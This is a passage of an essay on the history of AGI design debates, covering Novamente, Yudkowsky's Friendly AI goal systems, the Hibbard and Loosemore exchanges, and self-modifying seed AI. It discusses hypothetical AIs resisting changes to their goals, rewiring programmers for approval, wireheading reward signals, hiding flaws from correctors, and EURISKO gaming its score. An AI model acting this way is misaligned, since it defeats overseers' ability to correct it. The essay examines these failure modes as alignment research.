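Goertzel had defended the recombining of old concepts against Yudkowsky, and Novamente has a simple process for it, called blending. Blending creates a new node and copies to it some of the links from each of two existing concepts. It might combine part of "couch" (low, has a gap underneath) with part of "drawer" (closed, has to be opened) to represent a kind of hiding place the system has never encountered. Most blends would presumably be useless, but under the attention economy, an Atom that no process uses loses its funds and is eventually removed from memory.

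Novamente can also form new concepts from patterns in its own activity. It records which MindAgents acted on which Atoms and when, and it links Atoms that have repeatedly been useful at the same time. A group of Atoms that tend to become important together is called a map. Goertzel (2007) gave the example of nodes for "cat", "mouse", "tail" and "furry". When the system detects that it keeps using these together, it creates a new node for cat-related things and connects it to all of them. It can then reason about the group as one item.

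These processes give Novamente a much looser account of concepts than LOGI's. Yudkowsky required that a concept be able to alter a mental image. Blending and grouping do not guarantee this, but they are far easier to program than LOGI's kernels.

### The Easter egg hunt

Goertzel used a thought experiment about a children's game to explain how the parts should cooperate. One player hides eggs and the others look for them, with a different hider each round. The system had never played the game, and Goertzel conceded that a sceptic might fairly call his account "a kind of highly technical science fiction".

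The system first records what it sees, for example that agent 3 is about a metre tall and found egg 134 under couch 4 with little effort. Pattern mining across many such records shows that eggs in drawers tend to be hard to find. MOSES searches for statistically interesting rules and finds that short agents are much better than tall ones at finding eggs under the couch. It then finds that the same is true for eggs in the bottom drawers of cabinets.

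PLN combines these rules with the concept "low" and infers that short agents are better at finding eggs in low places. The conclusion is useful for the game and has a surprisingly high truth value, so it receives a lot of attention, and further inference generalises it to the rule that agents are good at finding eggs they can easily see. The system next infers that an agent who finds something has usually just seen it. This makes "see" important and prompts MOSES to look for patterns in what the system itself has and hasn't seen.

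Several times, the system has seen another player move an object and reveal an egg behind it. If it already has a general concept of an agent that includes itself, it can conclude that it too may find a new egg by moving an object. It turns this conclusion into a Combo program that finds objects and moves them. The system has learned this new way of searching by watching other players, without a programmer telling it to look behind things.

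Goertzel expected a system that had learned the game in this way to pick up hide-and-seek faster than one that had not. He proposed using such transfer to test whether learning was general or fitted to one task. He also based the work on the hypothesis that doing science requires no mental mechanisms beyond those needed to hunt eggs flexibly and with awareness of oneself and others. If that is right, a team that gets a system to hunt eggs this way has finished the hard part of the architecture. The hypothesis mattered a great deal to the project because its ultimate goal was an artificial scientist.

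The scenario shows that, on paper, each part produces something the next can use. It is much weaker evidence that the system would follow this path. Goertzel assumed that the system records heights and effort, that it already has the concepts "low" and "agent", and that its attention settles on the one helpful generalisation among a vast number of true but useless ones. Goertzel and Pennachin's chapter identified the size of the search as the main obstacle to mining complex patterns. They proposed that the methods together would narrow the search, and Goertzel assumed in the Easter egg hunt that they would.

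### What the software did in AGISim

The real experiments took place in AGISim, a three-dimensional simulated world resembling a video game, in which Novamente controlled a small humanoid figure and a human teacher controlled another. The team based its curriculum loosely on the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of children's mental development, beginning with the behaviour of infants. The team wanted the system to learn "without cheating", meaning that it would be taught only through its interactions with the teacher in the simulated world.

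The tasks included fetching objects, playing tag, matching words to objects, and Piaget's A-not-B test. In that test an adult repeatedly hides a toy in one place, A, and then hides it in another, B, while the infant watches. Younger infants often keep searching at A. According to Goertzel, the software could do these tasks "in various cases". He gave no success rates or numbers of trials, so we can't tell from his account how reliably it did them or how much help it needed.

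Fetch received the most detailed treatment. In *Probabilistic Logic Based Reinforcement Learning of Simple Embodied Behaviors*, Goertzel, Heljakka and colleagues (2007) described a system that learned the game through rewards, including rewards for partial success. Pattern mining found regularities in what the figure perceived, PLN reasoned about them, and another component ran the resulting programs to move the figure. The researchers left out evolutionary learning and the attention economy to see what PLN could do by itself. This was a sensible test of PLN, which many people would expect to suit theorem-proving better than chasing a ball, but it did not test how all the methods worked together.

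Two of the methods, MOSES and PLN, did cooperate in a smaller experiment. MOSES learned from examples in AGISim that if one thing is near a second and the second is near a third, the first is near the third. The team then entered English sentences about which countries are near each other, and a separate language program converted them into Atoms. PLN applied the rule to Korea, China and Pakistan, and concluded that Pakistan is somewhat near Korea. The rule is only roughly true, since many short distances can add up to a long one, and Goertzel himself called the use of the language program cheating. Still, the system used a rule it had learned from objects in a virtual room to reason about places it had never perceived.

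The version in AGISim ran on one machine and had fairly crude methods for deciding which inferences to make. PLN and MOSES were not yet fully integrated. Goertzel wrote that the team would clearly need more of the architecture, above all the attention economy, to get beyond the infant level. In early 2007 he estimated that a complete artificial infant would take another seven to ten person-years of programming and testing.

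Outsiders could not easily check what the design could achieve, because the company published only its general features. Goertzel said the company withheld the details for safety. If the design could produce human-level intelligence, somebody might use a full description to build a dangerous system.

### A self that nobody programs

Goertzel's most ambitious claim was about structures that have no module in Novamente's design, such as the self and reflective awareness. The designers expected these to emerge from the interaction of the parts, and Goertzel said that this attention to emergent structures set Novamente apart. By a self he meant a model that the system builds of itself from patterns in its own behaviour and in the world's response.

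The process is supposed to alternate between combining and explaining. The system acts, observes what it did, and looks for a simple explanation of what sort of system would behave that way, which becomes its model of itself. It combines this model with its other knowledge to choose further actions, which it then has to explain. Goertzel predicted that after a great many rounds the model would stop changing much, as a child's sense of self becomes more stable after infancy. He called the result an attractor, the mathematical term for a pattern that a changing process tends towards and then stays near, but added that the self would not strictly be one because it may shift over long periods.

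He also described how this might start in AGISim. The Atoms for one player's arms, legs and head keep becoming important together, so the system groups them into a node for that player's body. It does the same for the other players and its own figure, then puts all these bodies in one category because they are similar. It learns that walking goes with certain leg movements. The same movements follow when it sends certain commands to its own figure, so it learns that it can do what it has seen the others do. Many such associations, often used together, would form the beginnings of a self-model. In the egg hunt, the system could use this model to pick out the players whose bodies most resemble its own and imitate the best egg-finders among them.

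Very little evidence supported any of this. Playing fetch and tag does not require a self-model, and Goertzel reported no sign that one had formed. His account depends on the process that turns a group of Atoms into a new node, but the book still listed that process as a planned MindAgent, and he did not mention it among the components that ran in AGISim. He acknowledged that such ideas were hard to validate scientifically at that stage.

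The project's history also gave some reason for doubt. In 1994 Goertzel built a program called Antimagicians with very few built-in structures, hoping that the structures of a mind would emerge from experience. Goertzel and Pennachin reported that they did not, and Webmind and Novamente had much more structure built in as a result. Adding structure was a reasonable response to the failure, but we can't infer from the failure how much structure is enough.

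Even if a self-model emerged, it might not be accurate. The system would have forgotten many of the events that had shaped it, and Goertzel thought that a model could be useful without being completely right. Mistakes could also be self-reinforcing. A system that believes it can't climb won't try, and its record of never having climbed will then support the belief. Goertzel noted that a system might never discover such a mistake unless it also knew that trying things more or less at random is often useful.

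## Goals as an explicit part of the design

Goertzel expected Novamente to develop a self without anyone programming one, but neither he nor Yudkowsky wanted an AI's main goals to emerge that way. LOGI and Novamente each have a part that holds the goals and a rule for working out what else is worth doing because of them.

### What makes an event desirable

An AI built on LOGI would value a few things for themselves, its supergoals, and everything else only because it predicted that they would lead to a supergoal. Yudkowsky defined the desirability of an event as its own value plus the value of every later event that the AI expects it to lead to, each weighted by its probability:

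desirability(E) = value(E) + Σ P(F | E) × value(F)

Here value(E) is what E is worth for its own sake, and P(F | E) is the probability that F will happen as a consequence of E. The sum covers all later events F, including consequences of consequences. Most events have no value of their own. Catching a bus, for example, is desirable because of what the passenger can do at the destination. Yudkowsky knew this was the classical definition of utility. He was usually scornful of classical AI, but he defended this definition because it produces more complex behaviour than it first appears to.

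An AI that applied the formula from scratch to every possible action would have to work out the whole chain of consequences each time. Once it has found that B usually leads to Z, it can instead make B a subgoal and look only for ways to bring about B. In CFAI, Yudkowsky described subgoals as stored intermediate results, which an AI with enough computing power could do without.

The shortcut sometimes gives the wrong answer. If the supergoal Z is a thriving houseplant, with a desirability of 100, and wet soil (B) leads to a thriving plant in 90% of cases, then B has a desirability of 90. Emptying a certain bucket over the pot (C) wets the soil in 90% of cases, so if C inherits desirability from B, it gets 0.9 × 90 = 81. But the bucket contains seawater, and a plant watered with it never thrives, so P(Z | C) and the desirability of C are both 0. (Yudkowsky gave the case only in letters, so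 the plant and the figures are invented.) The mistake has the same form as concluding that penguins fly because most birds do. "Wet soil" describes many situations, and C produces an unusual one.

To fix this, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI refine its descriptions, in this case from "wet soil" to "soil wet with fresh water". He expected this to push the AI towards concepts that pick out real causes. The AI would also have to watch for side effects, since an action can achieve a subgoal while preventing the outcome the subgoal was meant to bring about.

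Unlike prediction, planning depends on what the AI's actions can change. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause any, so only causal links can pass on desirability. If something will happen whatever the AI does, it gives the AI no reason to prefer one action to another. In an example in CFAI, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, so the AI gains 14.81 by doing A. A subgoal with an 83% chance of leading to A therefore has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If one consequence of A becomes less valuable and the desirability of A falls to 19, the subgoal's desirability falls to 8.35. Nobody has to edit the subgoal, because its desirability follows from the AI's other values and beliefs.

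### A single supergoal

Yudkowsky designed the goal system in CFAI around this property. Its only supergoal is Friendliness. He called the arrangement a *cleanly causal goal system*. It contains only supergoals, beliefs and decisions, because every subgoal is a belief about what leads to what. For instance, the subgoal "improve yourself" is the belief that a more capable Friendly AI would do more good in future. If the AI stops believing this, it no longer has the subgoal. No goal competes with Friendliness, because anything that doesn't lead to Friendliness has no desirability.

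The system also limits how programmers can give an AI goals. They might want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself instead of helping the few people within reach. They could get this quickly by making self-improvement a second supergoal with a high value, but Yudkowsky ruled that out. The programmers should work out why they want the AI to improve itself, presumably so that it can help more people later, and give the AI that reason. Somebody on a mailing list suggested that an AI should have several top-level goals and that these should conflict. Yudkowsky answered "Quintuple bonus BLEAH!" to the idea that they should conflict.

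A single supergoal also turns many moral questions into factual ones. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A traffic-control AI with the same goal doesn't need programmers to tell it which party is right, because it can find out which side is safer.

The design looks convenient for anyone who wants to know an AI's motives, since there is only one thing at the top to examine. The AI's actions alone would be a poor guide. Yudkowsky pointed out that a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. An observer who sees the flames can't work out the mind's goal without knowing about that belief.

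By September 2000, before he published CFAI, Yudkowsky had also noticed that the best way to do most tasks, such as playing chess, is much the same whether the ultimate goal is to help people or harm them. A learning AI would therefore build up a lot of knowledge around its subgoals and very little around Friendliness, which would stay "crystalline and brittle". If he was right, most of the AI's daily work would look the same even if the goal that programmers most needed to understand were wrong.

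### Why the supergoal should not be fixed

An error in the only supergoal would affect everything the AI did. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about a programmer who tells an AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy." The AI decides to transform the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer protests, the AI refuses to revise its goal because a revised goal would lead to fewer copies.

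The refusal follows directly from the rule for desirability. Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers want to delete G3. If the AI allows this, its future self will work towards only G1 and G2. Judged by the AI's current goals, that future fulfils two out of three. Refusing fulfils all three, so the AI refuses.

In a second version of the story, the programmers try to fix the problem by giving the AI a higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with the goal system. The AI now accepts the correction and proposes to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

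The solution in CFAI is for the AI to treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself. Yudkowsky called this *external reference semantics*, and compared three ways in which an AI might represent what it is trying to do:

1. "I am trying to achieve whatever is stored under concept G0025." The AI can satisfy this by replacing the contents of G0025 with something easier.
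2. "I am trying to fulfil requests, respect people's wishes", and so on through a fixed description. The AI has no reason to cheat, but it will defend the description against the programmers who want to correct it.
3. "I am trying to achieve the thing that this description approximates." The AI now has a reason to welcome corrections, as a traveller has a reason to welcome a better map.

With the third kind of goal, the AI treats a programmer's objection as evidence that an action is unFriendly. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI starts out 90% sure that an action is Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is Friendly in 90,000, and the programmer mistakenly calls it unFriendly in 9 of them. It is unFriendly in the other 10,000, and the programmer says so in 9,000. Once the AI hears the objection, it knows that it is in one of these 9,009 worlds. Because it expects false objections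 to be extremely rare, the probability that the action is unFriendly rises from 10% to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9%.

That expectation also comes from the programmers, who have told the AI that they know what Friendliness is. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular but didn't think it fatal, because the AI can check some of what programmers say against other evidence. An AI that started out convinced that programmers' statements were worthless might never be persuaded otherwise by anything else they said.

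He also warned against simply attaching a number to each supergoal and calling it a probability. If the numbers just go up and down when certain signals arrive, the AI has several goals of varying strength, and it may end up pursuing the signals. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he wrote. An engineer who found the figure 0.9 beside a goal would have to trace how the AI used it to learn whether it was a probability or only a strength.

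### Aileen and the horrified programmers

Programmers might also make mistakes in the structure of the goal system, which an AI could not correct by improving its description of Friendliness. Yudkowsky proposed *causal validity semantics* to address these mistakes. The AI traces the process that produced it, from the programmers' intentions through their typing to its code and actions, and looks for accidents. In his small-scale example, an AI plans to type "friendly" and finds a stray "q" after "fr". Unless it has some reason to think "frqendly" is better, it deletes the "q" and continues typing. He wanted the AI to treat a bug, or a badly designed goal system, as the same sort of accident.

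On 23 June 2002, Yudkowsky posted an imaginary conversation to SL4 to show what he meant. A programmer reminds an AI called Aileen of the "mommy and daddy" stories, in which the programmers are horrified and the AIs can't understand why. The programmer explains that such horror is a sign that something went wrong between the design they intended and the AI they built.

It is only a sign, though, and the programmer gives Aileen a counterexample. Selfish programmers might be horrified if their AI became more intelligent and concluded from their own inconsistent philosophy that it should be altruistic, even though the AI would be wiser than they were. When Aileen asks how this differs from the original stories, the programmer replies that the people in those stories would still object if they became more intelligent, but the selfish programmers would change their minds.

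The programmer then asks Aileen to lean towards believing the programmers while its intelligence is below or not far above theirs. If Aileen defers to them and they are wrong, they can probably repair the damage, but nobody can if it defies them and they are right. Aileen points out that an AI whose reasoning was fundamentally flawed would feel sure of itself and override the advice. The programmer suggests that Aileen always allow some chance that any statement is false. This hardly helps, because general doubt gives Aileen no particular reason to side with the programmers.

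A second suggestion works better. All of Aileen's moral reasoning depends on what the programmers intended, so if it can see a real error of theirs now, it will probably still see the error after cooperating for a while. Aileen accepts this and concludes that if the programmers start contradicting what they had said about how to recognise mistakes, just to get it to agree, they are probably the ones who are wrong. The programmer confirms this.

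The conversation makes the aim much clearer than the abstract definition does, but Yudkowsky wrote both sides of it, so it specifies the intended behaviour without testing it. He remarked that anyone who really had such a conversation would be in serious trouble, because an AI able to follow it should have learned this material long before. Even so, he felt "tentatively ready" to call CFAI "structurally inescapable". He meant that if he could imagine something going wrong, the AI should be able to recognise it as wrong from its model of him as a fallible programmer. This gives no protection against errors that neither he nor the AI would think of.

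Yudkowsky knew of a gap in causal validity semantics, which relies on the rule that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. An AI gets its purpose from people, but people came from evolution, and evolution came from chemistry that had no purpose to pass on. If the rule held all the way back, no purpose would be valid. Yudkowsky argued that a rule which eliminates everything also eliminates itself, but admitted in CFAI that he was "still slightly shaky" on what should replace it.

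### Novamente's goals

Novamente had no single top-level goal unless someone set one up. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) describes a node named MaximizeFriendliness, which was one goal among others. Programmers who wanted something like Yudkowsky's hierarchy could continually add activation to this node and encourage the system to form links that made other goals subgoals of it. The supremacy of Friendliness would then depend on settings and learned links, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to build it into the structure.

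In Goertzel's later and fuller account, a goal is an Atom that represents a predicate, a condition that can be satisfied to some degree. Top-level goals belong to a Supergoal Pool, and each one's weight is determined by how much currency it gets. Goertzel noted that these goals also need some of the long-term currency, or the system might accidentally delete them.

A condition B becomes a subgoal of goal A if the system has learned that achieving B tends to lead to A. A then promises B some of its currency, which B can claim when it needs to pay for an action. In Goertzel's example, the goal of playing fetch has 10 units to spend and requires both getting the ball and delivering it. It promises currency to both subgoals on condition that they claim no more than 10 units in total. If either of two subgoals would be enough alone, the goal can promise the full amount to both and cancel one promise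 when the other subgoal claims the currency.

These promises pass along one link at a time, so Novamente could make the seawater mistake. "Thriving plant" would fund "wet soil", which would fund emptying the bucket, and the payment rule doesn't check whether emptying the bucket helps the plant. The system could withdraw the money once its reasoning or experience revealed the problem.

Novamente also has to choose which goals to work on. For each goal, it estimates how likely it is to achieve the goal, to what degree, and with how much effort. Even without a plan, it can make a rough estimate, for instance by assuming that a goal is about as achievable as similar ones. One MindAgent uses these estimates to maintain a pool of active goals, and another picks goals that offer a lot of currency and have a good chance of success. An engineer who saw Novamente working on a goal could not infer that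 the system valued it highly, because the goal might just take little effort.

New goals can arise by blending old ones, just as new concepts do. Unlike a subgoal in CFAI, which exists only because the AI predicts that it will lead to the supergoal, a blended goal can exist before the system has found any use for it. But all promises of funding ultimately come from the supergoals, so the system wouldn't devote many resources to a blend that served none of them.

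In a May 2002 essay on AI morality, Goertzel set out what the top-level goals should be. Novamente's simplest goal was to increase the satisfaction of its PleasureNode, which was loosely modelled on the chemical and electrical signals that make people feel pleasure. Programmers could wire the node to respond to anything that code could measure. Goertzel's examples were the creation of new patterns, the diversity of known patterns and the preservation of useful old ones, which he called "Easy" values.

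The "Hard" values included life and the happiness of others. Nobody could write code that gave a young Novamente pleasure when people were happy, because the system would have no concept of happiness until it developed one itself. Once it had, the concept would probably be spread over many nodes and links, and engineers would struggle to find them all and connect them to the PleasureNode without changing the concept's meaning.

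Goertzel therefore preferred to train the Hard values. Teachers would repeatedly give the system pleasure, through a direct mechanism, when it was with living things and happy people. The system would have to recognise emotions, and Novamente didn't yet have the sensors or software for that. He postponed that work for at least a couple of years because he thought other problems were harder.

Goertzel also thought Yudkowsky had put the wrong kind of value at the top. In his theory of mind, the most abstract concepts naturally control the more concrete ones, and being good to humans is quite concrete. He expected an AI with this value at the top to reverse the order when it rewrote itself. He acknowledged that the theory was a hypothesis and that both men were relying on intuition.

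Yudkowsky's objection to goals that refer to a signal applied to the PleasureNode. If Novamente found a way to satisfy the node without creating patterns or making anyone happy, its simplest goal would give it no reason not to use it. The plan also meant that programmers would specify the values that were easy to measure and leave the system to learn the ones they cared about most. A decade later Goertzel no longer expected certainty from any design, and in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee that an advanced AGI would be friendly to people.

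### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to base an AI's whole motivation on something like Goertzel's training method. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) first criticized the alternative, complaining that the recommendations of Yudkowsky's institute used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions. CFAI's definition of Friendliness required the AI to know most of humanity well enough to separate what people have in common from their individual differences, which he argued only a superintelligence could do. Until then, he argued, the AI's values would come from its programmers, or more realistically from the corporation or government that employed them.

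Yudkowsky replied within a day. He agreed that the terms needed definitions and called CFAI "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses, and computations it knew how to perform. He was less worried about selfish owners than about people who got the definitions wrong and built an AI that did something they hadn't intended. He also thought Hibbard's call for regulation assumed that government workers could look at an AI's design and tell what its morality would do, and he rejected that assumption.

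Hibbard proposed that experts in human behaviour train an AI to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The AI would then learn by reinforcement, repeating and refining whatever actions led to more happiness. In a passage that another SL4 member quoted, Hibbard argued that safety depended on an AI's values and not on control over its thoughts, and that its learning and reasoning only had to be accurate.

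On 29 May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that a drug that produced euphoria would satisfy such an AI, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. Hibbard answered the next morning, starting from the claim that the essence of intelligence is a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of actions.

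In later versions of the example, smiley faces replaced the mannequins. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore quotes the main exchanges in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that had learned from examples to distinguish smiling people from frowning ones, and asked whether it would also classify a microscopic picture of a smiley face as smiling. If it did, a superintelligence that used the network to define its goal might cover the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

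Yudkowsky answered in 2011 that even a million labelled photographs don't determine how a network will classify something unlike any of them. He added that even if the training happened to exclude smiley faces and tiny dolls, the AI would still fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

Hibbard is right that a superintelligence would know the difference between a person and a picture, but that doesn't settle what would motivate it. It would use that knowledge to get the highest score from the network that defines its goal. If the network scores the picture highly, knowing that it is a picture gives the AI no reason to stop pursuing that score. Yudkowsky's case depends, however, on the network staying the same while the rest of the AI becomes more intelligent. If the experts kept correcting the network, they might catch the error in time, unless the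 AI hid the problem or prevented them from fixing it.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard were still arguing in June 2006. Yudkowsky thought the problem applied generally to reinforcement learning and to supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. Hibbard said Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem. One imaginary network can't prove that every learned goal will fail, but it does show a weakness in judging a goal by performance. A network that has learned what its trainers meant and one that also accepts smiley faces could give identical answers to every test photograph.

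### Loosemore and the many weak constraints

Loosemore sided with Hibbard and blamed explicit goal statements. The design he criticised stores knowledge as symbols with clear meanings, combines them into statements about the world, and expresses its goals in the same form. Another component breaks the goals into subgoals and looks for the action with the highest expected utility. Critics of AI often imagined telling such a machine to maximise human happiness, then discovering that it intended to put everyone on a dopamine drip.

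Loosemore thought this story contradicted itself. A machine intelligent enough to overpower humanity would know that it makes mistakes, that its concepts have vague boundaries, that its information may be out of date, and that it often has to cut a search short. Yet in the story it treats its conclusion about the drip as beyond question, even while its programmers explain that the plan results from a design error. He called this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He doubted that such a machine could ever have become superintelligent, because it would presumably have ignored evidence just as stubbornly throughout its development.

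Loosemore also objected to the idea, which Yudkowsky had repeated in 2011, that an AI would rewire its programmers' brains to get their approval. He asked why an AI that was supposed to check its plans with the programmers wouldn't check that one. This is a good objection if the AI has to check before every action, but not if it is trying to maximise approval, since rewiring might then produce the most. Yudkowsky himself had ended the "mommy and daddy" story with an AI that asks first, because it remembers being wrong about its goals before and a few seconds' delay does almost no harm.

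Loosemore wanted to replace the goal statement with a large number of weak constraints that all act at once. The system's elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many constraints as they can. For a machine that looks after people, the constraints might be that people say they like what it does, don't struggle, and can still see their friends, along with thousands more. The drip might satisfy a few constraints but would violate most of them, so the system would settle on a different plan. No single badly worded constraint could do much harm. Loosemore called this approach "swarm relaxation" and believed that human minds work this way.

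In the comments under the essay, one reader replied with an example in which programmers write a definition of benevolence, B001, and tell the machine to maximise it. The reader argued that the machine may come to understand fully that people meant something else, B002, but has no reason to switch, because its goal is B001. Loosemore answered that the reader was merely reciting the view his essay had refuted. Another reader wondered whether a machine with a drive to seek the truth might start to care about real benevolence.

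The first reader had found a gap in the argument, because doubting your beliefs about how to reach a goal is different from doubting the goal. A machine could accept that it makes mistakes, check very carefully whether the drip increases happiness as its code defines it, and then go ahead. Knowing that it was fallible would protect people only if it thought it could be wrong about the goal too. Yudkowsky had invented external reference semantics to make that kind of doubt possible. He and Loosemore agreed that a machine with a fixed, literal goal would be a terrible thing to build, but Loosemore expected an intelligent machine to notice the flaw and recommend its own redesign, while Yudkowsky thought programmers had to provide the capacity for such doubt.

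Loosemore's evidence for weak constraints was that about seven billion human minds worked this way, while no general intelligence based on explicit logical goals existed. If he was right about how human minds work, this is fair evidence that his approach can produce intelligence, but weaker evidence that the result would be safe. Human constraints come from evolution and upbringing, and an artificial system with different ones could settle just as firmly on something terrible. Nobody had built a complete AGI of this type. Its individual elements might have no clear meaning, and its values would be spread across a great many of them. Programmers would avoid the risk of misstating its goals in a single explicit statement, but they would also have no such statement to read.

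## Self-modification and keeping the goals intact

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both expected their AIs to rewrite their own code eventually, and neither could assume that the goals would stay the same. An AI might revise its code many times, each time for a good reason, and end up with different goals because of side effects it hadn't foreseen. Goertzel called this "goal drift" in a 2008 blog post, *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, and said he had some new ways of thinking about the problem but no answer.

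### Seed AI

Yudkowsky used the term *seed AI* for an AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. He thought the five levels of LOGI had to produce some general intelligence first, because a simple program would have no intelligence to apply to its own design and so could not improve itself into a mind. Even then, the AI would start by improving small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that the programmers supplied.

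Like a human designer, the AI could change many interdependent parts together, which evolution can't do. In the genetic code, for example, three-letter sequences of DNA specify which amino acid a cell adds to a protein. There are 64 sequences for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many are redundant. But evolution can't easily give a redundant sequence a new meaning, because every gene that already used it would go wrong at the same time.

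The AI could also have a sense that people lack, a modality for code that Yudkowsky called a "codic modality". He compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex who has to paint pixel by pixel. The AI's codic modality would cover a simple teaching language, the languages the AI used internally, the language it was written in, and finally machine code. An AI with this sense might program better than people long before it matched them at anything else. Optimising compilers, which translate a programmer's code into fast machine code, were a modest precedent. They had replaced most hand-tuning because they were quick and unaffected by tedium, although an expert could sometimes still beat them on a short, critical passage.

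Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, an improver that stays roughly the same works on a growing stock of material. Human culture is an example, since knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains doing the learning have hardly changed. In the strong kind, the improvements also make the improver more intelligent. Progress would not necessarily be fast from the beginning, because a young seed AI would be so weak that its programmers would do nearly all the work. Later progress would depend on whether each improvement made the AI intelligent enough to find the next one, and Yudkowsky said nobody knew at what point this would start.

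### Parts that no longer come from the programmers

Once a seed AI has improved one of its parts, the programmers are no longer the only source of that part. Yudkowsky called this *self-encapsulation*. Suppose the programmers write a routine for searching memory and the AI rewrites it. If they later improve the AI's sense for code, the AI may rewrite the routine again without being asked.

Yudkowsky was interested in the feedback this creates. He did not discuss how it affects what the programmers know, but the effect seems fairly direct. Someone who understood the original routine perfectly would still have to study each new version. Self-encapsulation would therefore gradually make even the mechanism unfamiliar to its engineers.

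LOGI sets out the AI's progress in several separate lists of stages, and the table summarises three of them. An AI could be at different stages in different columns.

| Stage | What the AI can do with code | How its self-improvement goes | Who drives development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed up code without changing the method | It applies a few fixed routines and soon runs out of things to improve | Programmers, with no more help than a compiler gives |
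| 2 | Swap one method for another that serves the same simple purpose | More computing power finds a few more improvements, at a steeply rising cost | Programmers, while the AI improves a handful of parts |
| 3 | Invent and test new methods, using simple measures of how useful they are | It always has many small improvements to make, but only programmers open up new kinds | Programmers supply nearly all the creativity, and the AI does a significant share of the work |
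| 4 | Invent a process that adds to its intelligence and fit it into the whole system | Some improvements make it intelligent enough to find new kinds | Both make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time |

The lists stop there. Yudkowsky wrote that the obvious next stages were for the AI to equal its programmers and then overtake them, but that AI researchers treated the subject as taboo. He did not expect an AI to stay at the human level for long, because it would be a strange coincidence if the limits on machine intelligence fell exactly at that level.

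In late 2026, AI models write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research, which is around the third or fourth stage in the last column. They learned to program from huge amounts of text and code, without a sense designed for it. Much of their work goes into training and running the next model rather than rewriting parts of themselves that they understand. Some smaller systems come closer to Yudkowsky's idea. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) mentions one, MetaSkill-Evolve, in which a fast loop improves an agent's skills and a slower loop improves the skill that governs the fast one.

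### What survives a rewrite

The obvious way to protect a goal is to put it in code that the AI can't change. Lenat had to do this with EURISKO. One of the first rules the program wrote quickly earned almost the highest possible score, and the team found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. The rules could change all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat finally sealed off a small section from them. Another rule was to delete all machine-made rules because they were terrible, and it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

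Yudkowsky thought that a sealed section would probably work for a young AI but not for a mature one. He imagined programmers adding code that makes an AI believe the sky is green whatever its senses report. A young AI would believe it, but an AI that could examine its own beliefs would notice that this one didn't respond to evidence, and would correct it. Similarly, writing a craving for ice cream into the code would eventually work no better than typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream", because a mature AI would treat both as information about what its programmers thought.

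To survive, a feature therefore has to appear in the AI's picture of itself, or the AI may damage it by accident while changing something else. The AI also has to regard the feature as useful for its goals, or it will remove the feature as dead code. "Every feature needs to correspond to a subgoal in order to go on existing," Yudkowsky wrote. A fast sorting method easily meets both conditions. If someone replaces it with a slower one, the AI will change it back when it notices, and if someone deletes it, the AI will write another. At first the AI might keep a feature only because the programmers say it is a good idea, but someone would have to supply the real reason later.

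The same reasoning leads the AI to protect its goals, because it judges any change to them by the goals it already has. Yudkowsky argued that this isn't circular, because a goal and its representation in memory are different things. A man who says he cares about hamburgers because he would otherwise own fewer of them is using the goal to justify itself. But he can refuse a lobotomy because he values his intelligence without arguing in a circle, even though he uses his frontal lobes to decide.

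Yudkowsky thought that an AI would accept safeguards against itself. It would presumably recommend precautions for a new, untested AI built by someone else, and it should reach the same conclusion about itself, because he did not expect it to share the human bias in one's own favour. If an AI can't be sure whether it will become Friendly or unFriendly, a safeguard that would hamper it slightly in the first case and badly in the second is worth having.

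This is a better plan than a restriction that the AI will eventually be able to remove, but it depends on the AI's predictions. Goal drift, as Goertzel defined it, comes from changes whose effects the AI failed to foresee. An AI that wants to keep its goal can still lose it by mistake, and if it misunderstands part of itself, it will preserve the wrong thing.

### Wisdom tournaments

An AI that handles the problems its programmers prepared it for may still fail on one that nobody expected. Yudkowsky proposed testing for this with an exercise called a wisdom tournament. The AI takes a problem it has already solved and works out what it would have done without the preparation. If it would have failed, it looks for a general method that it could plausibly have had at the time and that would have led to the right answer. A patch that only supplies the answer doesn't count. People can't do this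 properly because they can't put aside what they have learned, but an AI could suppress the relevant memories and solve the same problem repeatedly.

In the harder tournaments, the AI would have to stay Friendly despite false information, random damage to its software, tempting arguments that the end justifies the means, and "an instinct to kill and destroy". If the AI ran an altered copy of itself, it might create a hostile AI, and Yudkowsky thought running the copy in an isolated section of the computer would be only one small barrier. He wasn't sure how to solve this, but his best idea was for the AI to imagine the altered self in a specially marked form, see each of its thoughts, and stop it if it began planning to escape.

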